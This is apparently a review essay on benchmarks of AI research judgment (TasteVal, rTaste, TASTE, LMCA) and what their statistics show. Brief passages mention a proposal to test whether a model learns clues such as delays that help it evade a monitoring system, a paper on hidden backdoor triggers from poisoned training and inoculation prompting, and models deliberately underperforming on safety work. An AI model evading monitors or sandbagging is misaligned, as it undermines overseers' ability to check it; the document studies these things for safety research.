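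Spending more on thinking seems to help, and it needs no extra GPUs. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. On six tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at maximum effort, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is wide enough that there may be no improvement. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early, as careful human researchers do.

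Other choices favour the models. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though few AI researchers would now work without it. A pilot study by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, gives an idea of how much this could matter (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). People had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much TasteVal's experts would have gained from it, but experts working with a current model might well beat that model working alone.

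The division of labour may also have been harder on people than on models. Jaffe and Sherburn tested its effect on models by letting Opus 4.8 do its own coding. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed the coding agent, so the split made no measurable difference. They did not run the same test with experts, many of whom are probably used to reading their own code and looking through raw output. On average, the monitor rejected between five and six of each expert's proposals, mostly for missing details, and fewer than one of Opus 5.5's. Rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice. Still, the experts were learning an unfamiliar way of working, while Opus 5.5 was writing instructions for an earlier model from the same company.

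### When the measure of progress is hidden

Every task in TasteVal has a score that takes a few minutes to compute and closely reflects the final result. Many research projects have no such score, and the researchers must first decide what would count as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which participants did not get the scoring rule, the validation data or any scores. They told participants only that a hidden score existed and roughly what it measured.

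Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The multipliers also don't show whether the models would fall behind experts under the same conditions, because the experts worked on the ordinary version, with the score visible. Experts would probably do worse without the score too.

Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that it guessed were similar to the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for a missing measure is part of research judgment, and Opus 5.0's approach was more sensible here.

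METR found a larger weakness on a task with no automatic score. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). TasteVal's results therefore provide little evidence of how models perform on hard-to-verify tasks, which are common in AI safety.

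### Recombining known methods

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the solutions were. Claude Fable 5.0, with access to the web, sorted 540 of the models' submissions into four classes:

- tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings
- composed: a new combination of published components
- modified: a published component with a change to its structure
- invented: at least one component that does not exist in the literature

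No submission was classified as invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Most of the weaker solutions were tuned, while most solutions from runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 were composed. Modified solutions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the multiplier's rapid growth may slow if further gains require new ideas.

The experts didn't invent any methods either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Combining published methods may be the best way to improve a score with 40 GPU hours. Testing whether models can invent a method when a problem needs one would require problems that known methods can't solve.

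### Reading the results

The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Training the same model twice with different random numbers gives slightly different scores. If the score varies by 0.02 from one run to the next, an improvement of 0.01 in a single run means very little. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check.

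Experts also tended to change one thing at a time and to abandon experiments that were going badly. They cancelled about five per run, compared with fewer than one for Fable 5.1. The model usually bundled several training runs into one experiment and cancelled only when the code had a bug. Because of this bundling, the table's figures for proposed experiments understate how many training runs such a model carried out.

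The leading models may have done so well despite these habits because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise, so treating a lucky result as real seldom did them much harm. The experts' caution would help more in a field where each measurement is noisy and expensive. The comparison also comes from reading selected records, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure how much better a model would do if it adopted the experts' habits.

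A participant who could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. They gave a model the description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones from the same run, and had it predict the new score. To make errors comparable across tasks, they divided each one by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run.

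Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on this scale. Chance variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two figures, which puts their error at about 0.41. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and at that pace models would close 90% of the gap in about 2030.

The compute multiplier rose much faster over the same period, so better prediction of scores is unlikely to be the main reason for its rise. Models may have got better at thinking of things to try, or at building on their results. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings.

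### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives participants the problem, so it does not test whether they can tell which problems are worth solving. This gap affects forecasts based on its results. Jaffe and Sherburn put the growth rate they estimated from TasteVal into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. In the model, improvements in research taste alone can make each doubling in the speed of AI research come faster than the last. Using their rate raised the share of simulations where this happens from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the abilities TasteVal measures.

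A test in political science casts some doubt on that assumption. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. They preferred GPT-4's study designs only 9% of the time, but usually preferred designs from models released in 2026. They still considered most of the models' research questions less valuable than Snyder's.

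However, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. The models may therefore be bad at choosing questions, or the graders may not share a standard that a model could meet. The proposals Zhong and colleagues studied matched later AI papers more often on problems than on solutions, but a match does not show that a problem was worth choosing.

### Ranking one's own proposals: rTaste

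In rTaste, Kanke let six models choose their own questions. For each of seven recent papers on language processing, each model proposed five experiments, forecast their results, and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Coding agents attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

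The auditors and two other AI judges considered 194 of the models' proposed experiments sound, valuable and new. AI reviewers judged that 126 went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers would not have thought of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 84 of those 126.

The models did less well at ranking the experiments. A model's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first was the favourite nearly as often (a difference of 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. So the results don't show that a model's ranking improves on running the first experiment it listed, which requires no judgment at the time of choosing.

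The models' first idea tended to be obvious. One of the seven papers described a faster way for a model to generate text and included an argument that the method was correct. The four larger models, working alone and in teams, produced eight sets of proposals for this paper, and all eight began with the same check of that argument. Models also favoured experiments that were likely to succeed. The experiment they ranked first met its preset threshold 47% of the time, and the one they ranked last did so 29% of the time. A safe experiment is a reasonable first choice if its result matters, but always choosing the safest option will rarely lead to a surprising finding.

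These results have no human baseline, so researchers might rank their own ideas no better than the models did. Only models judged the experiments' value, after seeing the results, and two of the three auditors were among the models under test. Kanke checked the auditors by planting a defect in copies of ten experiments. They caught eight and raised no false alarms about the originals, which suggests that they can detect unsound work but doesn't show that they can recognise valuable work. The auditors also ranked obvious experiments higher, so a model that put a bold and important idea first might have lost points for it.

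The models had little reason to rank carefully, because all five experiments would run regardless of rank. Participants in TasteVal bore the consequences of their choices, but they could recover from bad ones because they saw a new score after most experiments. A model that is poor at ranking ideas in advance could still do well on TasteVal by trying many and using the scores to decide what to do next. To make the ranking matter, Kanke proposes a study in which models and human researchers get the same fixed budget, divide it among their own proposals and revise their plans after the first results.

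## Judging AI safety research proposals: TASTE

In TasteVal and rTaste, coding agents ran the experiments, so there were results to compare with the models' choices. Much AI safety research has no such results, so Baig and colleagues used the preferences of safety researchers instead. The best of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal that a researcher preferred in 60% of pairs. They estimate that another researcher would pick it in 77%. But the researchers had first discussed the proposals with a colleague, and most of their lead comes from pairs involving four proposals.

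### Writing the proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 project proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers never thought to test. The team discarded questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

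Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, in batches of four. An AI grader kept the best of each batch. An AI agent picked three of the remaining 20, favouring proposals that differed from one another and resembled the human ones. Finally, the model rewrote each proposal ten times and an AI judge chose the best version. This produced 135 proposals of less than a page each. One proposal for the monitoring question was to test whether a model that has worked inside such a system picks up clues, such as delays, that help it avoid detection.

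### Scoring, discussion and filtering

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. Each first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher) and rating their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions, or about ten minutes per proposal.

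Each of TASTE's labels comes from one researcher's revised scores. The two proposals in a pair could answer different questions, but Baig and colleagues kept the pair only if that researcher had strong confidence about both and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That reduced the set to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

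To check the labels, Baig and colleagues compared a researcher's preference with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who had rated the same question. The table shows how often these held-out raters agreed with that researcher.

| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
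| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |
| Same filters, proposals answering different questions | 79% |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% |

The first five rows cover proposals that answer the same question. Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement was above chance only when a researcher had strong confidence after discussion, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. In the rest, agreement was 42% to 46%.

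The rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance, because each figure is based on fewer than 80 comparisons. About half of the comparisons behind the 68% came from one researcher. But averaging the solo scores of the two discussion partners gave only 57%, which is some evidence that talking did more than cancel out random errors.

The estimate of 77% is also approximate. Often no held-out rater had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score from whoever had rated it. The comparison can be wrong if one rater is stricter than the other, and they think this method slightly understates agreement. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement. But they had compared possible filters by their effect on agreement among these same researchers, which may have raised the figure. Dropping different pairs to meet the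 ten-appearance limit gives estimates from 70% to 82%.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Fable 5 classified 129 disagreements from summaries of the recorded discussions by their main cause:

- different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will work in new settings (23%)
- different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty (21%)
- one researcher had misread the proposal (17%)
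- one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work (9%)
- both found the text confusing (6%)
- it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question (5%)
- other reasons (19%)

Misreading, confusing text and missing knowledge account for about a third of the disagreement, and a conversation can often clear these up. Different expectations about facts are harder to resolve, because the researchers would need to run an experiment or wait for future AI systems.

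Two researchers can weigh criteria differently without either making a mistake. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while another disliked it for lacking novelty and for "just executing the prompt". They understood each other but kept their rankings.

### The models' scores

The models read the researchers' scoring guide and predicted which proposal a particular anonymous researcher had scored higher. They judged each pair in both orders, with and without the questions that the proposals answered. Baig and colleagues averaged the resulting probabilities. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right, for some of the models.

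| | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden | All 92 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 31 | 47 | 69 | 61 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 33 | 53 | 66 | 65 | 59 |
| Grok 4.5 | 28 | 50 | 57 | 56 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33 | 44 | 59 | 61 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 39 | 52 | 59 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 56 | 47 | 43 | 41 |
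| Held-out researchers | 82 | – | 76 | – | 77 |

The 19 models averaged 52%. If they had all guessed independently, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time. Fable 5 was probably not just guessing, since it correctly judged 69% of the pairs with different questions when it could see the questions. Its overall accuracy also rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. When it scored each proposal separately, the same increase in effort raised its accuracy from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with effort in both settings. The study did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

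Scores also depended on the prompt. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead of a prediction, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. When they added examples of the researchers' past ratings to the guide, Kimi K3 reached 66% but Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models often drew crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a researcher liked. The best score from so many combinations of model and prompt will be partly luck, but 60% is not a firm limit on what these models can do.

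Some models' judgments depended on which proposal came first. Swapping the two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average. Fable 5's changed by only 4 points, which is no more than it changed when the model judged the same pair twice in the same order. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though the final score averages over both orders.

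A larger problem was that the models gave too much weight to the question. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications rested mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% for the other pairs. According to the scoring guide, all the proposals answer their questions well enough, and raters should judge the ideas themselves. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs, though there are only 18 of these. It would not have improved Fable 5's overall accuracy, because its accuracy on the other 74 pairs fell from 69% to 61%.

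The way Opus 4.6's proposals were selected may have made this habit more harmful. The AI grader was told to mark down proposals that drifted from the question, so the selected ones probably all answered it fairly well. The small remaining differences in how well they answered it would be a poor guide to quality.

### Could noise in the labels explain the gap?

If two raters agree 77% of the time, the noise-ceiling formula gives each an accuracy of ½ × (1 + √0.54), or about 87%. A perfect judge would then score 87% on TASTE, and Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a real accuracy of (0.60 − 0.13) / (0.87 − 0.13), or about 64%. If the formula's assumptions hold, label errors make the gap between Fable 5 and a perfect judge look smaller than it is.

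Several of the formula's assumptions do not hold. It treats the label and the held-out judgment as equally reliable, but the labels come from researchers with strong confidence, while held-out raters could have any level of confidence. If the labels were right 95% of the time, held-out raters would need to be right only 80% of the time to produce the same agreement (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77). The ceiling would then be 95%, and Fable 5's real accuracy would be about 61%.

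The pairs also differ in difficulty. If researchers always agreed on clear pairs and chose at random on the others, the ceiling would be 77%, and the held-out researchers would already have reached it. The formula assumes that one proposal really is better and that raters err independently. But the researchers sometimes disagreed about what matters. They may also share biases, because all ten came from two neighbouring communities, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels.

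### How much depends on four proposals

If the 92 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for Fable 5's score would be about 50% to 70%. The researchers' interval, based on 85 pairs without ties, would be 68% to 86%. The interval for the 17-point gap would be about 4 to 30 points, which excludes zero.

But the pairs are not independent. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, or 40 of the 92 pairs. A judge who misreads one of these proposals may get most of its ten pairs wrong. If success on two pairs that share one of these proposals is correlated at even 0.15, the interval for the gap includes zero.

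When Baig and colleagues removed these 40 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. An eight-point gap on the remaining 52 pairs could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply that on the 40 removed pairs the researchers scored between 86% and 89%, and Fable 5 about 58%. The researchers evidently had a clear opinion of those four proposals that the model did not share. It is uncertain whether they would lead by as much on new proposals.

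### Did the researchers have an advantage?

In an online discussion of TASTE, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before finalizing their scores and the models had not. This matters because the researchers did not agree reliably before the discussion. Even strongly confident researchers whose initial scores were at least two points apart matched the held-out raters only 59% of the time on proposals from different questions, and 46% on proposals from the same question. Fable 5's score was at least as high, but it was measured against the revised labels. A closer comparison would check the held-out researchers' solo scores against the same labels.

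The TASTE team accepted the description of the procedure but defended the comparison. They argued that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a prompt that imitates a discussion, so varying the reasoning effort is the more principled test. They conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. They had left out that qualification because the discussion involved only two people and less than an hour of work per label. The reader still objected that people who see the headline will conclude that even the best models have poorer taste than researchers. The reader also asked whether a debate between several copies of a model would close the gap. Nobody has tested this on TASTE.

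A second reader thought that the researchers and Fable 5 both had too little to work with. The researchers had only ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. An experienced researcher with a day to read the literature might rank the proposals differently, and so might the model.

The filters also favour the researchers, because they keep only pairs on which a researcher was sure, and no filter selected pairs on which a model was sure. Baig and colleagues had a good reason to filter, since labels that other researchers contradict half the time can't be used to score anyone. Over the full set of proposals, the researchers matched each other about half the time, so even a model with excellent judgment could not have matched their labels much more often than that.

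The AI screening may also have helped the researchers. The AI grader had already removed proposals with weaknesses that a model could detect, and its instructions included criteria taken from sessions with experienced researchers. The remaining proposals would then differ mainly in ways that models find hard to judge. A test with unscreened proposals could show whether models are better at rejecting bad ideas than TASTE suggests.

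### Agreeing with researchers and being right

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so a researcher's preference is the only standard for judging them. To learn how the models' preferences differed from the researchers', Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models tended to prefer the proposal they rated as more important, but the researchers' choices were only weakly related to those ratings. The researchers tended to choose the proposal the models rated as more novel, although the models' own choices were almost unrelated to novelty.

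This difference can be large. Opus 4.8's ratings of novelty correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.51, but its direct predictions of those choices were right only 55% of the time. Its ratings apparently captured something the researchers valued, but its predictions gave that too little weight. This part of the gap might be easy to close with better instructions or a little training.

Closing this gap would not necessarily make the model a better judge of research, since the ideas that Si and colleagues' reviewers had rated as more novel no longer scored higher than the others once people carried them out. The safety researchers might still be right to value novelty, because a proposal that repeats published work wastes time however important its topic. Carrying out some of the 50 proposals would help settle this.

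In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from an earlier AI system in a real selection round for the fellowship, without telling the selectors. They had picked the two by hand from 40. One came last and the other ranked 37th of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues take this partly as evidence that models can write good proposals, and partly as a sign that reviewers can tell little in half an hour or less.

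For some safety problems, one can judge a research idea by trying it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods substantially reduced the failures and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. TASTE is more useful for questions such as which failures future systems will have and whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

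### Should anyone publish such a benchmark?

Another reader objected that TASTE is in effect a benchmark of general research taste, which Anthropic can use to improve its models. Better research judgment would speed up safety work, but it would also speed up the development of more powerful AI, and the gain in safety work might not make up for that.

The TASTE team replied that companies will build tests of research judgment anyway for work that experiments can score, because those tests are cheaper and easier to expand. Nobody knows how far skill at such work carries over to questions without a clear measure, and the team sees reducing this uncertainty as TASTE's main benefit. They also doubt that training for one hard-to-verify task improves judgment in general, since models would probably be much stronger already if it did. They acknowledge that a large collection of such benchmarks would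 let companies find training methods that generalise, and that other AI researchers could copy their method of collecting labels, though they expect safety researchers to use it more. The benchmark is available only to safety researchers, on request.

TASTE is too small to be much use for training. With 92 pairs, it can reliably distinguish two versions of a model only if their scores differ by roughly 14 percentage points or more. Its labels record the preferences of only six researchers, so a company that selected models by their TASTE scores would mostly be selecting for agreement with those six. The labeling method is more likely to have an effect, good or bad, if someone applies it to thousands of pairs.

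frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that AI companies should compete openly on safety research. A large public benchmark would show which tasks people can hand to which models, and could reveal a model that deliberately does badly at safety work. On the worry about speeding up AI in general, frmsaul replies that so much money and talent already goes into making models more capable that one more benchmark would add little. But the proposal is mainly about tasks with a number that anyone can check. frmsaul expects people to go on deciding which numbers are worth improving, and that decision requires the kind of judgment TASTE tries to measure.

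### Working out a safety paper's next experiments

A model could be bad at ranking proposals but still good at identifying what a project needs next. In July 2026, researchers tested the second ability with four recent AI safety papers. They showed models each paper's main finding, hid its other experiments, and asked for up to 64 proposals for next steps. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal matched a hidden experiment.

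The share of hidden experiments recovered varied more between papers than between models. Seven models together recovered all 8 from one paper, 11 of 12 from another, 7 of 9 from a third and 2 of 7 from the fourth. GPT-5.5 recovered the most from the two easiest papers combined, averaging 6.0 of 8 and 8.8 of 12, although GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the first (6.5). Fable 5 averaged 4.2 and 6.0, fewer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each average comes from only four runs, so small differences between models mean little.

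The hardest paper reported that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish seems well behaved until a question mentions fish or the sea. It also showed that inoculation prompting, a known safety technique, can leave the same kind of hidden trigger. Inoculation prompting trains a model on bad behaviour together with an instruction that requests it, so that the model behaves well when the instruction is absent. None of the models being evaluated connected the technique to hidden triggers. When the researchers revealed one of the experiments on inoculation prompting, the models sometimes proposed the closest variation but missed the two deepest follow-ups.

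This doesn't show that the models planned badly. One suggested testing whether someone who had not seen the training data could discover the trained model's trigger. This was a sensible experiment, but it scored nothing because the original researchers had not run it. No human researchers attempted the task, so the share an expert would recover is unknown.

The test also had technical problems. The researchers first reported that two models had memorised one of the papers, but a critic pointed out that one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out before the paper did. The researchers agreed that their check for memorisation was poor. The critic did not think any model had memorised the papers, and was more concerned about the small samples and whether the prompts had drawn out the models' best work.

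Because 64 proposals are allowed, this mainly tests whether a model can think of the right experiments. Someone with the budget for four experiments also needs the model to rank the right ones first. When limited to four proposals, Opus 4.8 recovered three hidden experiments from one of the easy papers, but an average of 0.5 from the paper on hidden triggers.

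## Judging arguments where no experiment can decide

The safety researchers who rated TASTE's proposals often disagreed about which was better overall. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had experts make a narrower judgment of how badly one objection damages one argument. The experts' ratings were closer to one another than to those of GPT-5, the best model in the study, though one researcher supplied nearly all of the labels. In August 2026 the team combined this test with two others into an index. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on it, and the team estimates that a perfect judge would score about 91.

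### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

AI safety researchers often have to rely on argument, partly because they are reasoning about AI systems more capable than any human. Cooper points out that such systems have no obvious precedent and that there is no clear way to model them. People may also have to get some decisions right the first time, without the chance to learn by trial and error.

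Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody can realistically find out the true answer and no accepted method would settle it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer. Many questions are only partly conceptual. For example, a mathematician can prove that no voting rule satisfies a certain set of conditions, but it takes argument to decide which conditions a fair rule should satisfy.

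People who disagree about such a question may still agree on how good a particular argument is. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob objects that the theory has problems when total well-being is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that the objection is sensible, and that it hardly matters if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few major debates, but that both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

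### How the ratings work

The dataset is called LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each item consists of a text that takes a position and a critique of that position. The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. The raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

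- centrality: how much it would hurt the position if the claims under attack were false
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true
- clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument
- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection
- overall: how good it is, all things considered

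A critique's centrality multiplied by its strength measures how far it refutes the whole position. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z has a 75% chance. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique gives good reason to halve one's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. This matches the fall in the chance of Z from 75% to 62.5%, which is also a sixth.

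Raters often couldn't tell whether a critique was a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product of strength and centrality when they score a model.

### An objection that Claude Opus 4 misjudged

Many philosophers hold that purely factual statements can never imply a moral one. One position in the dataset offers a counterexample. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Both look like statements of fact, but together they imply that he morally ought to marry her.

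Three raters gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to a critique claiming that the premise about Bertie and Madeline already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. A better critique, which the same raters scored 0.95, 1 and 1, places the "ought" in the other premise, that all her beliefs are true. That premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

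Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. It noted that the premise describes a belief, but accepted that the belief's content "smuggles in" a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

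A reader can see that Opus 4 was wrong without deciding whether facts can ever imply obligations, but this example is close to pure logic. Many other critiques depend on how plausible an assumption seems, and the right score for those is less certain.

### Who rated the critiques, and how closely they agreed

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version of the dataset. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, and two others 68 between them. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques, and Cooper rated all but 16. It contains 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 critiques have only one rater.

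The table shows the average difference between sets of ratings, where 0 means they are identical. The overall score makes up half of this measure and the other scores the rest. The last column shows how GPT-5 did on the same critiques against the same standard.

| Ratings | Compared with | Average difference | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld (209 critiques) | Cooper's first ratings | 0.139 | 0.208 |
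| Kastner (127) | Cooper's first ratings | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen (103) | Cooper's first ratings | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Each of six raters, before discussion (up to 52) | Final group average | 0.081–0.127 | 0.169 |
| Each of six raters, after discussion (up to 52) | Final group average | 0.058–0.069 | 0.169 |

The last two rows come from a validation set of 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours and revised their scores. They had been told not to change a score just because others disagreed.

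The figures in the last row are low partly because each person's own ratings count towards the average. Everyone had also heard everyone else's reasons, so there was no held-out rater to help check whether the discussion had made the ratings more accurate or only more similar. In TASTE, the researchers talked in separate pairs, so Baig and colleagues could check this.

Cooper's recheck of her own ratings is better evidence that care improves them. She rechecked most of them before seeing anyone else's scores, and their average difference from the final group average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Some of that drop may again be because the group average includes her own ratings, but it suggests that many of the early disagreements were slips that a rater can find alone. Partly because of such slips, even a judge who gave exactly the final averages would have differed from Cooper's first ratings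 by 0.126.

Three disagreements remained large after the discussion. One was about how to interpret the text. Another was about the claim that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom because nobody has actively interfered. The critique is that if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by their government, it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it 0.70 to 0.78. The third was about forced ethnic mixing in housing, where the critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Its ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether the position already accounted for that right.

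On another critique, raters who held opposite views about its conclusion ended up agreeing closely on its strength. Shared opinions about the conclusion cannot explain this agreement, so it is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset. The raters may still share assumptions about what makes an argument good. The four who did most of the rating are co-authors of the paper, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Philosophers from a different tradition could test whether shared assumptions affected the ratings by rating the same 52 critiques.

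### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives LMCA a weight of 60% and two newer tests 20% each. One, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. The other, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. The questions concern cases where an agent's choice is evidence about what others will do, for example because someone has predicted the choice or because the agent is dealing with copies of itself.

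In the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second. Philosophers disagree about which to choose, but they can agree on what a given theory recommends. DTBench scores only questions with a correct answer and records models' views on disputed cases separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the score for random guessing at 40%. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, so the test can hardly distinguish the best models any more.

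The LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, as Epoch AI explains. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that a perfect judge would score about 85. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, which gives the index a ceiling of

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The August results do not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Opus 5's ratings must correlate with the experts' at 0.56 or more, because even with 100 on both of the smaller tests, it would have needed 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach LMCA's ceiling in about a year.

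The 2025 study had models rate critiques of the same position and penalised them for getting the order wrong, with larger penalties when the human scores were further apart. GPT-5's error was 0.080, GPT-4o's was 0.146, and that of random ratings was 0.173. Random ratings should receive half of the possible penalty, so GPT-5 got about 77% of the comparisons right, weighted by the gap between the human scores, and GPT-4o about 58%. Extra reasoning time made little difference, perhaps because developers had trained reasoning mainly on mathematics and code.

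Models may score higher partly by recognising who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are nearly always strong, while those by models are disproportionately weak. But they also deliberately added critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, and others that those judges had wrongly rated highly. Nobody searched similarly for critiques that human raters tend to misjudge, so the comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models.

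The index also measures reasoning about many subjects besides AI. According to the 2025 release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, a small minority of LMCA's items were then about areas such as AI safety and decision theory. A high score on arguments about voting or personal freedom is indirect evidence of good judgment about alignment.

### Scoring a judge who is better than the raters

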